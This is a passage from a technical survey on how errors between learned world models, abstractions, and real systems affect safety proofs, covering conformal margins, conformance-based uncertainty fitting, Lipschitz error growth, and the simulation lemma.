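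Both of those proofs are valid, but each relies on a wrong rule. In the first, the rules left out a way of collecting fuel. In the second, the agent had blamed a failed shot on limited range when the terrain had blocked it. The verdicts happened to be right at the budgets tested, but with a budget of 40 on the second level, the same model would have produced a proof that a winnable level was impossible. When Pan and colleagues told the agent only that a cheaper win existed, it found both mistakes within four more attempts and proved the correct costs.

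Pan and colleagues show that a model can support an impossibility proof without covering everything the game can do. It only has to reproduce every optimal winning sequence, a condition they call a sufficient cover. If the game could be won, it would have an optimal winning sequence, and the model would contain it, contradicting the proof.

Checking this condition is the hard part, because anyone who could list the winning sequences that use the least of the budget would already know whether the level can be won. Pan and colleagues instead examined every move that the game program allows within the budget and checked that the proofs' conditions held for those moves. This extended five of the six proofs to the game itself. The method can't be used for a road or a warehouse, which has no such program to examine.

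### Uses that don't depend on a proof

An unproved abstraction can still reveal real failures, because someone can replay each predicted failure on the system. Replaying a string on a network takes a fraction of a second, but a replay on a physical robot takes longer and may break something, so there the abstraction is most useful for deciding which tests are worth running.

Abstractions can also help explain what an agent does. With a model like the one for the lunar lander, a checker can compute the best chance of success after each available action and compare it with the agent's choice. Tappler and colleagues propose using this comparison to analyse trained agents, guide their retraining, and warn of unsafe behaviour while an agent runs. Such an explanation is a hypothesis about the agent, best tested by intervening on it. Beckmann and colleagues did this by changing the taxi network's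 internal position and checking whether its next turn changed to match.

Explicit rules also help when a prediction fails. If a proof is valid but its conclusion is false in the environment, at least one of the assumptions it used must be wrong. Pan and colleagues tested how much this helps by putting one wrong rule into a model of the first budgeted level. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the model, its proof and access to the game, and asked it to find a move whose result the model predicted wrongly. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, in 29 when it also had a list of the rules the proof used, and in 30 when it was told exactly which rule was wrong.

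## Measuring the gap between the network and the environment

The toy example used an assumed one-step error of 0.1. For a real system, engineers usually have to estimate the error by comparing recordings of the environment with the network's predictions. Lützow and Althoff write that a real-world system has no reachable set, and they define one only as the limit approached by taking more and more measurements.

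### When the environment is an equation

Proof is possible if someone has written down equations and only wants to know about the system they describe. Abate and colleagues start from equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + d, where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes and d is a disturbance no larger than δ. They train a small network N to approximate f and look for a number ε such that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ, for every state x in the region of interest

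A learner fits the network to sample points, and a certifier then searches for a state where the error exceeds the bound. The certifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, so it checks the whole region at once instead of testing individual points. If it finds a bad state, the learner adds that state and some of its neighbours to the samples and retrains the network. If it proves that no such state exists, the bound holds everywhere in the region.

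Along any trajectory of the equations, the rate of change differs from f by at most δ, and f differs from N by at most ε − δ. The rate of change therefore differs from N by at most ε, so every trajectory of the equations is also a trajectory of the network with a disturbance of up to ε.

This method proved all six benchmark systems safe, taking between 19 seconds and about five minutes on each. Flow*, an established tool that analyses the equations directly, was much faster on two of them and failed on the other four. The networks had only 10 to 28 neurons, and the certifier took most of the time. Abate and colleagues name the amount of computation SMT solving needs as one of the two main obstacles to larger systems.

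A certificate of this kind applies to the real system only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately. For example, a proof about a jet engine doesn't cover ice in the intake if the equations leave it out.

### A margin from paired runs

Without equations for the whole system, an engineer can still run the real system and the model side by side. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns such paired runs into a safety margin. The equations of motion are known, and a network replaces the camera. It generates a 96 × 96 pixel grayscale image from a state of two numbers, and a controller network turns the image into a command. Unlike those in the taxiing and braking studies, this image generator has no latent variables, so nobody has to choose a range for them.

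The network was trained on 10,000 pairs of states and images, with penalties for two errors. The first was the pixel difference between the generated and real images, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter are usually darker than the background. The second was the difference between the controller's commands on the two images.

To calibrate the margin, they draw k starting states at random. From each one they run the real system for T steps, which gives states s₀, s₁ and so on, and then run the model from the same start, which gives ŝ₀, ŝ₁ and so on. The score for the pair is the largest deviation at any step:

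δ = max over t of ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖₁

The norm here adds up the absolute differences in all the state variables. They sort the k scores from smallest to largest, and the margin Δ is the score in position

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the failure rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 pairs and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest score. With ten pairs, the formula asks for the 11th smallest of ten scores. The method then returns an infinite margin, because ten pairs are too few to support a 95% claim. The minimum is 19.

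This procedure is called conformal prediction. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to land in any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in one of the lowest r places is therefore at least r/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This bound holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the margin is then large.

The last step is to enlarge the model's reachable set at each time step by Δ in every direction. The model's own run always lies within its reachable set, because the method that computes the set is sound. The real run stays within Δ of the model's run with probability at least 1 − α. Geng and colleagues' theorem combines these two facts to show that the real run stays inside the enlarged sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α.

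In the toy example, the real vehicle is 1.0 ahead of the network after ten steps, so every score is 1.0. Widening the abstraction's final range of 8.5 to 9.5 by 1.0 on each side gives 7.5 to 10.5, and the false proof fails. Widening every step by 0.1 gave the same range, but here the engineer measured the drift over the whole run directly and didn't need a one-step error.

### What the margin costs

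Geng and colleagues tried the method on three standard control tasks. They divided the starting states into small cells and computed, for each cell, the set of states the model could be in after 20 steps. They counted a cell as proved if that whole set lay inside the goal. As a check, they ran the simulator with its own camera images from 100 random starts in every cell, and called a cell truly successful only if all 100 runs reached the goal.

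| Task | Cells | Goal at step 20 | Margin Δ (95%) | Recall without margin | Recall with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3,600 | Pole within 12° (0.209 radians) of upright | 0.093 | 0.852 | 0.130 |
| MountainCar | 6,400 | Position at least 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.964 | 0.941 |
| Pendulum | 5,000 | Angle within 0.15 radians | 0.049 | 0.929 | 0.646 |

Recall is the share of truly successful cells that the method proved. Precision, the share of proved cells that were truly successful, was 1.0 in every case, with or without the margin. (The paper's text is inconsistent about which class these scores refer to, but this is the only reading under which recall falls as the sets grow.)

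There were no false proofs for the margin to remove in these experiments, and on CartPole it removed most of the true ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this loss to CartPole's instability, which makes small errors grow quickly. The size of the goal matters too. Once the margin is subtracted, the model's pole has to end within 0.116 radians of upright, a little over half of what the goal allows. On Pendulum the margin takes up a third of the tolerance, while on MountainCar the car only has to reach 0.522 instead of 0.5.

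Part of the CartPole loss looks avoidable. The score adds the error in the cart's position to the error in the pole's angle and takes the largest total over all 20 steps, but the goal concerns only the angle at the last step. Scoring only the error in that final angle would give a margin of at most 0.093, and possibly much smaller, and the same ranking argument would justify it. The experiments already enlarged only the final set. A claim about the intermediate steps, such as "the cart never leaves the track", would need the full score and enlarged sets at every step.

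The margin depends heavily on the network's accuracy. In CartPole, it rose from 0.093 to 0.111 without the penalty on commands. With a GAN that had latent variables, it was 1.472, about seven times the tolerance on the angle, so no cell could have passed.

The "real" system in these experiments was a simulator, and both runs in each pair used the same equations of motion. The margins therefore measure only the error in the camera images. A physical cart with a sticky axle would also depart from the equations. The method could handle that without any change, because it compares states regardless of why they differ. But the margin would be larger, which would reduce CartPole's already low recall.

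### What the 95% refers to

The theorem applies to a run from a randomly drawn starting state. Geng and colleagues report one margin per task, which suggests that they drew their calibration starts from the whole set of initial states. If so, the 5% of runs that the theorem leaves uncovered could start anywhere in that set. The theorem would be true whether those runs were spread evenly or concentrated in 180 of CartPole's 3,600 cells, with every run from those cells breaking the margin.

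The guarantee is weaker for the cells with a proof, which are the ones that matter. With a recall of 0.130, the method proved at most 469 of the 3,600 cells. If these included all 180 bad cells, the real system could miss the goal from nearly two in five of the cells with a proof. A user who applied the 95% figure to a particular cell would be badly misled.

A guarantee for each cell requires calibrating each one separately. At 19 pairs per cell, the minimum for 95%, CartPole would need 68,400 pairs of runs.

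The 100 test runs per cell show that nothing like this happened, because even one failure in a proved cell would have lowered the precision. But 100 successes in 100 runs also give 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of a cell's starting states fail. This is a stronger guarantee than the theorem's, it applies to the individual cell, and it doesn't involve a network, a reachable set or a margin. If 100 real runs per cell are practical, an engineer may as well test every cell directly. Paired runs are worth using when the real system is slow or expensive to run and a few hundred runs have to cover thousands of cells, but then only the average guarantee is available.

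The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. With 19 pairs, the margin is the largest score, and there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that more than a tenth of future runs will exceed it. With 999 pairs, the true failure rate is almost always between 3% and 7%. An engineer who wants to state a confidence level as well as a failure rate needs the larger sample.

### Putting the uncertainty inside the model

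A single margin applies equally to every deviation, whatever its source. ConfID, the method in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (November 2026), instead adds uncertainty at particular places in the model. The engineer supplies a nominal model and a list of things that may differ from it. For a pendulum, these are the starting angle, the starting velocity, the torque, a disturbance to the motion and the sensor noise. ConfID then looks for the smallest uncertainty widths, one for each item, that let the model reproduce every recorded run.

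This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It minimises a weighted sum of the widths, with more weight on widths that enlarge the reachable sets more. The constraints require that, for each recorded run, some choice of deviations within the widths reproduces the measurements. Only these constraints depend on the conformance relation. Reachset conformance allows a separate choice of deviations for each time step, while trace conformance requires one sequence of deviations for the whole run. Simulation conformance also requires that sequence to reproduce the measured states.

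Most useful models are nonlinear, so ConfID linearizes the model along each nominal run and adds enough extra disturbance to cancel the approximation error. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested whether this disturbance was needed on a simulated quadrotor that was 5% heavier than its model. Without it, the simulation-conformant model's coverage fell from about 90% to 70% as they increased the noise. With it, the model reproduced every run used for fitting and about 96% of new ones, but its reachable sets were up to 30% larger.

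Lützow and Althoff point out that if the fitting procedure used overestimated reachable sets, the verification algorithm must overestimate them at least as much. Otherwise, a recorded output that barely fit inside the larger set could fall outside the smaller set used in the proof.

### How far the fitted widths generalise

A model that reproduces every recorded run may still fail on the next one. For n independent runs and d widths, the probability that the model covers a new run from the same distribution is on average at least

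1 − d/(n + 1)

To see why, suppose we refit the model with the new run included. At most d of the n + 1 runs would change the refitted model if removed. If the new run lies outside the original model, it must be one of these. Since all the runs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be among them, so the chance that the new run lies outside the original model is at most d/(n + 1). With a single width, this is the conformal bound with the largest score as the margin.

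There is also a version with a stated confidence. The model covers at least a share 1 − ε of new runs with confidence at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For the pendulum with five widths, 500 recorded runs are enough for 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

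The bounds held in simulation. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff fitted pendulum models to 2,400 random data sets, with a target pendulum 5% longer than the nominal one. Coverage fell below the 99%-confidence bound five times, fewer than the roughly 24 times the theory allows.

Another experiment compared ConfID with a split version that sets aside some of the runs for conformal calibration. Both used 200 quadrotor runs, and the comparison was repeated with 50 data sets. ConfID's coverage never fell below 90%, whereas the split version's did in up to 12 of the 50. Their average coverage was similar, but the split version's margin varied more because it depended on a small number of held-out runs.

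On the pendulum, the choice of relation mattered more than the choice of method. The reachset-conformant models contained the outputs of about 99% of new runs step by step, but could not reproduce any new run from beginning to end. The trace-conformant models, which support claims about whole runs, reproduced about 98% of them with reachable sets of nearly the same size.

### Recordings from an industrial robot

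The strongest test of ConfID used measurements from a physical KUKA robot arm with six joints. The nominal model again consisted of physical equations, not a network. A generic list of uncertainties would have needed at least 24 widths, too many for a useful bound with so few runs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff therefore used their knowledge of the arm to reduce the list to 7 for trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance.

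With 200 recorded test cases, the formula guarantees an average coverage of 96.5% for the 7-width model. The trace-conformant model covered about 98% of new test cases. An engineer could use the second formula to claim at least 94% coverage with 95% confidence. Fitting the model took about a second.

Each test case behind these figures is a window of five samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, so the model has to match the robot's behavior for only about half a second. The researchers cut the windows at random from 34 recorded trajectories, and the new test cases came from the same 34. Windows drawn this way satisfy the independence assumption, but the guarantee covers only further windows from those recordings, not new motions. The researchers also smoothed the signals before fitting, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the fast vibrations that the filter removed.

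Steep changes in the dynamics also cause problems. Because the robot's friction changes sharply when a joint is almost still, the bound on the approximation error for the simulation-conformant model grew without limit over several steps, although it worked for a single step.

### A neural network and a physical brake

ConfID needs a nominal model with smooth equations, and some neural networks qualify. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026) applies an earlier method from the same family to a network and a physical car brake on a test bench. The hydraulic unit stands in for a purchased component whose workings are secret. A network with 16 hidden neurons learns to predict the next brake pressure from the last ten pressures and the last ten commands.

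The researchers added uncertainty at each hidden neuron, at the predicted pressure and at the sensor. The fit set 16 of the 18 uncertainty widths to zero, leaving one at a hidden neuron and one at the sensor. The resulting model's predicted range contained the measured pressure in all eight braking tests.

Eight tests can't support a guarantee for 18 widths, because the formula's lower bound on the probability is 1 − 18/9, or −1. Guaranteeing an average coverage of 95% would take 359 tests. The researchers say that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the workflow but that useful guarantees would need considerably more. They also trained the network on the same eight tests they used to fit the widths, so the agreement on those tests is little evidence of how well the network would match a ninth. Every test used the same sequence of pressure commands, so the data don't cover a driver pumping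 the brake.

A model based on the physics of the brake did better. Fitted to six of the tests, it also enclosed the other two. This is encouraging, but even if only its six widths count as fitted parameters, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

The brake experiment is the closest one here to the full problem, in which a neural network predicts the motion of a physical machine. It also provides the weakest evidence, because each test required heating, cooling or wetting the brake on physical equipment, and the time this took limited the number of tests. The studies with thousands of runs used simulators.

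### Bounds for every state

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, try to bound the error for every state and command instead of averaging it. Their nominal model is a short set of equations and their target is a detailed simulator. They train a network γ(x, u) to give an upper bound on how far apart the two can be after one step from state x with command u.

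They choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance ε_x of one of them, and sample commands so that every command lies within ε_u of one. For each combination they run the equations and the simulator for one step, and they train γ until it is at least as large as the gap at every sample. To cover the points in between, they assume that the gap is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it can change. Their theorem then states that, for all x and u,

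gap(x, u) ≤ γ(x, u) + L₁ × √(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L₂ × ε_x + L₃ × ε_u

L₁ is the steepest slope of the network γ, and L₂ and L₃ are the steepest slopes of the true gap with respect to the state and the command. The proof bounds the true gap at an untested point by comparing that point with the nearest sample, where the true gap is at most γ. Between the two points, the true gap changes by at most L₂ × ε_x + L₃ × ε_u, and γ changes by at most L₁ times the distance.

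The theorem is correct, and anyone who knows the weights of γ can bound L₁. But the simulator's equations are unknown, so Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the other two slopes, L₂ and L₃, from a finite number of runs. If an estimate is too low, the bound may fail. The theorem was meant to cover what happens between the samples, but it still requires knowing the slopes there.

Suppose a wheeled robot crosses a patch of oil less than a centimetre across that lies between sample points. If it slips by 0.1 metres there, the gap rises by 0.1 within a centimetre, a slope of at least 10. Sangeerth and Jagtap estimated slopes of about 1 in their experiment with such a robot. Their samples would have missed such a patch, so the data would not have shown that the estimate was wrong. When a wheel hits a kerb, the next position can jump, and then no finite slope is large enough.

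The theorem also assumes the target is a fixed function, so the same state and command must always lead to the same next state. This may be true of a simulator, but on a real floor, repeating a command rarely gives exactly the same result, and one run per sample point wouldn't show how much the results vary.

The bound can be loose even when the assumptions hold. The wheeled robot moves at up to 1 unit per second along each axis, so it covers at most 0.30 units per axis in a 0.3-second step. At the sample points, the network's bound on the gap was at most 0.11 for the first coordinate. The reported constants imply a correction of about 0.20 for the points in between, nearly all of it from the slope limit of 10 that Sangeerth and Jagtap allowed for γ. The total can therefore reach 0.31, slightly more than the robot can move in a step. Where the bound is that high, a controller designed around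 it could not guarantee that the robot makes any progress. A lower slope limit would reduce the correction, if the network could still follow the gap.

In the experiments, accounting for the gap helped. A controller designed for the equations alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one designed with γ reached the target safely. A pendulum controller kept a simulated pendulum within its limits only when the design included γ. Each result is a single demonstration, and it would have been the same even if the true slopes were somewhat larger than the estimates.

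Both targets were simulators, Gazebo for the robot and PyBullet for the pendulum, and Sangeerth and Jagtap leave physical systems to future work. Collecting enough data from a physical system would be a serious obstacle. Covering two coordinates and two speeds at the stated distances takes hundreds of millions of combinations. At 0.3 seconds each, a physical robot would have to drive nonstop for more than two years, not counting the time to move it to each new starting point.

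## How errors combine along the chain and over time

Sangeerth and Jagtap's bound covers one time step, but a safety claim may cover hundreds. The abstraction also has its own error in addition to the network's. To draw conclusions about the environment, an engineer has to add the two errors and work out how fast the total grows over those steps.

### Adding the two errors

For systems with randomness, a common measure of one-step error is the total variation distance, which also appeared in the transition loss of Delgrange and colleagues. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next state, it is

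TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Some papers use the L1 distance instead, which adds up the differences for all outcomes and is always twice as large.

Over all states and actions, let e₁ be the largest distance between the abstraction's predictions and the network's, and let e₂ be the largest distance between the network's predictions and the environment's actual behavior. For any set of next states, the abstraction's probability is within e₁ of the network's, and the network's is within e₂ of the environment's, so the abstraction's is within e₁ + e₂ of the environment's. The abstraction uses cells instead of exact states, but its predictions can still be compared with the other two because every set of cells is also a set of states.

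*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes the same rule for approximate bisimulation, where related states may differ by up to ε in their transition probabilities. In its example of a chain with n links, each state differs from the next by only 1/n, but the first state never moves to a certain target and the last always does. An engineer who simplifies a model a hundred times, with an error of 0.01 each time, may therefore end up with no guarantee, because the errors can add up to 1.

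### The same errors over a whole run

Let e stand for e₁ + e₂, and imagine running the abstraction and the environment side by side, from the same state and with the same policy. Their distributions for the next state overlap by at least 1 − e. We can therefore link their random choices so that both make the same move with probability at least 1 − e, which mathematicians call a coupling. If they have agreed so far, the same is true at the next step, so after T steps the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)^T. An event that depends only on those T steps happens in both of two identical runs or in neither. This gives

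difference in the probability of any event within T steps ≤ 1 − (1 − e₁ − e₂)^T

Suppose e₁ is 0.001, e₂ is 0.004, and the model checker finds a failure probability of 0.01 at each of three horizons:

| Horizon | Allowance for the two errors | Bound on the real failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 200 steps | 0.633 | 0.643 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.993 | above 1, so useless |

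Most of the allowance comes from the network's error. At 200 steps, a perfect abstraction of the same network would reduce the bound only from 0.64 to 0.56, while a perfect network with the same abstraction would reduce it to 0.19. The taxiing problem of Akinwande and colleagues lasts 320 steps, and to keep the allowance below 0.01 for that long, the two errors together would have to be less than about 0.00003.

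The formula's bound can't be tightened without more information about the errors. If a model predicts that a route is always clear, but in reality a forklift hits the robot with probability 0.005 at every step, the robot crashes within 200 steps with probability 0.633. Spork and colleagues give a similar example in which two systems differ by exactly the amount the bound allows.

### Claims about unlimited time

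For any error above zero, the allowance approaches 1 as the horizon grows, so the formula gives no useful bound over unlimited time. A better proof would not fix this, because states that are almost identical at each step can have very different long-run outcomes. Spork and colleagues describe three states that are within ε of each other, however small ε is, but the system's probability of eventually reaching a goal is 0 from one, 1/2 from another and 1 from the third. Similarly, a model might predict that a robot will stay in a room when it actually has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving at each step. The model's error per step is tiny, but over unlimited time the robot is certain to leave.

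Some claims that a system will stay safe forever are false even of a perfect model. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, point out that a random system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if part of the safe region is one the system never leaves once inside. With Gaussian noise, a bounded safe region normally has no such part, because a disturbance large enough to push the system out is always possible. The probability of staying in the region forever is then zero.

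A sound covering chain avoids the problem because its error is zero. Otherwise something has to stop the error from accumulating, and the simplest thing is an end to the task. Spork and colleagues quote a theorem for the probability of ever reaching some goal, which in a safety problem would be a crash. If N is the number of steps until the system either crashes or can no longer crash, the two systems' crash probabilities differ by at most

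e × (average value of N)

With an error of 0.005 and deliveries that take 20 steps on average, the bound is 0.005 × 20 = 0.1, even though some deliveries take much longer. The theorem requires a label that marks exactly the states from which a crash is impossible, and the two systems must agree on that label. If the model treats a docked robot as permanently safe but a forklift can still hit it, the bound doesn't apply.

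### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is reinforcement learning's version of this calculation. It concerns the value of a policy, which is the expected sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount γ is 0.99, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

Suppose the model has the right rewards, and its transition probabilities are within ε_T of the true ones in every state, measured by the L1 distance. The classical lemma states that

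error in value ≤ γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

With ε_T = 0.02, this comes to 99 out of a maximum of 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a better bound:

error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ × (1 − ε_T/2))

For the same figures it is about 50.

The classical proof adds the full one-step error at every step, even for the share of the probability that the model has already misplaced. Over a long horizon, it can therefore count more misplaced probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions. At least a share 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives each step, as in the coupling argument. If ε_T is 0.1, for instance, the classical bound is 495, nearly five times the largest possible value, while theirs is 83. For very small errors the two bounds are almost equal. The reachability bound of Delgrange and colleagues,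 39.6 for CartPole, similarly exceeds its maximum of 1.

The new bound is the tightest possible using only the one-step error, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In one system, the agent stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has a chance of ε_T/2 per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The discount of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance per step that the process ends. The model error adds another 1% chance per step that the rewards stop, so they last about half as long on average, and about half the value is lost.

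These figures are for one policy evaluated in two systems. If an agent uses the model to choose its policy, that policy may fall short of the best one by up to twice as much, because the model's estimates can be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. In the example, the doubled bound is 99.5 out of 100.

### When the one-step error is the problem

Learned models often go wrong within a few steps, and people usually blame compounding errors. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that the error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and give this as the reason some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

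Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the one-step error is often the real problem. The largest possible value also grows with the horizon, so the error as a share of that value grows only linearly. This is about as good as any method that learns from single transitions can do. But the lemma requires a small total variation distance, and practitioners typically instead train a network to return a single next state and penalise its distance from the true one.

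A prediction can be very close by that measure and still have the largest possible total variation distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of a system that randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁, and a model that does the same with a slightly different number c₂. If the possible outcomes never coincide, the total variation distance is 1, however close c₁ and c₂ are. In the toy vehicle example, the network predicts an advance of 0.9 and the vehicle advances 1.0, so the distance is already 1 after one step and cannot grow any further.

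Jiang also cites an experiment by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels generated images that the real system could never produce, and their errors then compounded badly. A model with a small total variation error would usually generate images that the real system could produce.

Training on distance can still work if states that are close together have similar values. This is a reasonable assumption for many control problems, but it fails for safety labels at the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In the toy example, a vehicle at 9.99 is safe and one at 10.01 is not. The remedy is to bound how far apart the two systems can drift and require the model to stay at least that far from unsafe states.

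### How distances grow

Suppose the environment and the network are both deterministic, and the network's prediction is never more than Δ from the true next state. Suppose also that the network is Lipschitz with factor K, meaning that its predictions for two states a distance d apart are at most K × d apart.

After some number of steps, the real system is in state s and the model in state ŝ, a distance d apart. At the next step two things can separate them. The network moves s and ŝ to points at most K × d apart, and its prediction from s differs from the real next state by at most Δ. The new distance is therefore at most K × d + Δ. Starting from zero and repeating this n times gives

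distance after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With a one-step error of 0.01, the result depends almost entirely on K:

| Growth factor K | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The toy vehicle has a K of 1, because two vehicles that start a certain distance apart stay that distance apart. Its error of 0.1 per step therefore adds up to exactly 1.0 in ten steps. When K is above 1, small differences grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues blamed this kind of instability for the many proofs they lost on CartPole when they added their safety margin.

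Asadi and colleagues also prove the bound for random systems, using the Wasserstein distance, and show that it is tight for deterministic linear ones. They show that K can be the factor of either the network or the environment, whichever is smaller. An engineer can therefore bound the network's factor from its weights and doesn't have to estimate slopes of the unknown environment as Sangeerth and Jagtap do. When K is the network's factor, the proof also needs the one-step error only at states that the real system visits, which are the states that recordings contain.

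Obstacles can make the factor K large. In a grid world that Asadi and colleagues describe, two robots in neighbouring squares try to move in the same direction, and a wall blocks one of them. The distance between them doubles, so K is 2, and an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 in ten steps. Their theorem assumes a fixed sequence of commands, so if a controller chooses commands based on the state, K has to include the controller's reactions. If the controller brakes fully on one side of a threshold and not at all on the other, there may be no finite K.

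When K is below 1, each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps, so the distance never exceeds Δ/(1 − K). With K = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, even after a million steps. This bound can also support a claim about unlimited time. It applies to systems in which the effect of past states fades, such as a room that returns to the temperature set by its heating and surroundings.

### Distance and probability together

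Many real models make small errors all the time and a large one occasionally. In *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016) describe such errors with two numbers, ε and δ. At each step, the outputs of the two systems being compared stay within a distance ε of each other, except with probability δ. Both numbers add across a chain, so if the abstraction matches the network with errors ε₁ and δ₁, and the network matches the environment with ε₂ and δ₂, then the abstraction matches the environment with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂.

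The engineer enlarges the unsafe region by ε before running the checker, then adds an allowance for δ to the resulting failure probability. Suppose a robot's abstraction is off by 0.05 metres and its network by 0.10 metres, and the network makes a larger error with probability 0.001 per step. The checker computes a probability of at most 0.01 that the robot comes within 0.15 metres of a wall over 50 steps. The allowance for larger errors over those steps is about 0.05, so the real robot, following a suitably adapted policy, hits the wall with probability at most 0.06.

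The error can often be divided between ε and δ in different ways. Haesaert and colleagues show how to replace a noisy system with a noiseless one by cutting off the rare large disturbances. Take a system with K = 0.9 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Disturbances of more than three standard deviations occur with probability 0.0027 per step. Without them, the noisy and noiseless systems stay within 0.3 of each other, but over 100 steps there is a 24% chance that at least one occurs. Cutting off the noise at four standard deviations instead increases the distance to 0.4 and reduces the chance to 0.6%. The larger distance is well worth accepting here, unless the robot has to pass through a very narrow gap.

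### Combining confidences

A bound estimated from random data can also be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. If two bounds each hold with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 5%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This rule, called the union bound, doesn't require the two data sets to be independent. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, each needs 97.5%.

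As in the random tests of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, raising the confidence level takes relatively little extra data. An interval model with 10,000 cells and ten successors for each cell has 100,000 intervals. For all of them to be correct with 95% confidence, each may have at most a 0.0000005 probability of being wrong. This takes four or five times as much data per interval as 95% confidence in a single interval.

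When one data set supports a bound for every state, confidence in the bound doesn't fall over time as accuracy does. Unless the data was misleading, the bound holds at every step of every run. But some definitions apply to each time step separately. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) builds a finite model of an unknown system and defines a simulation relation with confidence 1 − δ. One condition is that whenever the finite model is in the goal, the real system is in the goal with probability at least 1 − δ. If we knew only that 20 such statements each hold with probability 0.99, the union bound would guarantee only that they all hold together with probability at least 0.8. If they all depended on the same data set and failed together, that probability would still be 0.99.

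The failure rate in a conformal margin counts toward the accident probability, not toward the confidence in the result. Suppose 5% of real runs stray further from the model than the margin allows, and the checker computes a failure probability of 0.01 after enlarging the unsafe region by the margin. A real run can fail only if it strays beyond the margin or the model's run enters the enlarged region, so the real failure probability is at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The engineer's confidence in the 5% figure is a separate quantity.

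### What each pair of grades supports

The table shows what a proof about the abstraction lets us conclude about the environment, depending on the grade of each step. It applies if both error bounds hold in every state, or if the engineer measured both errors over the same states.

| Abstraction to network | Network proved to cover the environment | Network's error bounded with confidence 1 − δ₂ | Network only tested |
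|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The property holds in the environment, with no allowance for error | The property holds after an allowance for e₂, with confidence 1 − δ₂ | A theorem about the network, and test evidence about the environment |
| Error bounded with confidence 1 − δ₁ | The property holds after an allowance for e₁, with confidence 1 − δ₁ | The property holds after an allowance for e₁ + e₂, with confidence 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ | A bound for the network, and test evidence about the environment |
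| Only tested | No guarantee, though any failure that also occurs in the environment is real | The same | The same |

For a physical system, nobody can prove that the network covers the environment, so the best available result is in the middle column. The braking proofs of Akinwande and colleagues are in the top right because the first step is sound but the images were only tested.

An engineer could compare the abstraction with the environment without going through the network, as Delgrange and colleagues do. A good bound on that single gap would make the grades of the separate steps irrelevant, even for an abstraction in the bottom row. But the engineer would have to repeat the measurements on the real system whenever the abstraction changed, whereas a separate bound on the network's error would still be valid.

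### Why averages don't simply add

Error bounds that hold in every state are easy to combine but hard to establish. Luo and colleagues criticize the classical simulation lemma for requiring such bounds, because training reduces the average error and the worst error is hard to check. The formulas for combining errors assume a bound in every state, so an average error can't simply be substituted.

Suppose an abstraction differs from its network by 0.001 on average over randomly generated inputs, and the network differs from the environment by 0.004 on average over recorded drives. These averages are taken over different states, so their sum, 0.005, isn't the average error over any set of states. The network might always be wrong in one shortcut, which makes up 0.4% of the recordings, and be correct everywhere else. If the checker's policy spends half its time in that shortcut, the network's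 average error for that policy is 0.5.

Jiang describes the standard correction, which multiplies the average by the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the data contains it. In this example the ratio is 125, and 125 × 0.004 is indeed 0.5. If the data doesn't include a state that the policy visits, the ratio is infinite and the correction gives no bound.

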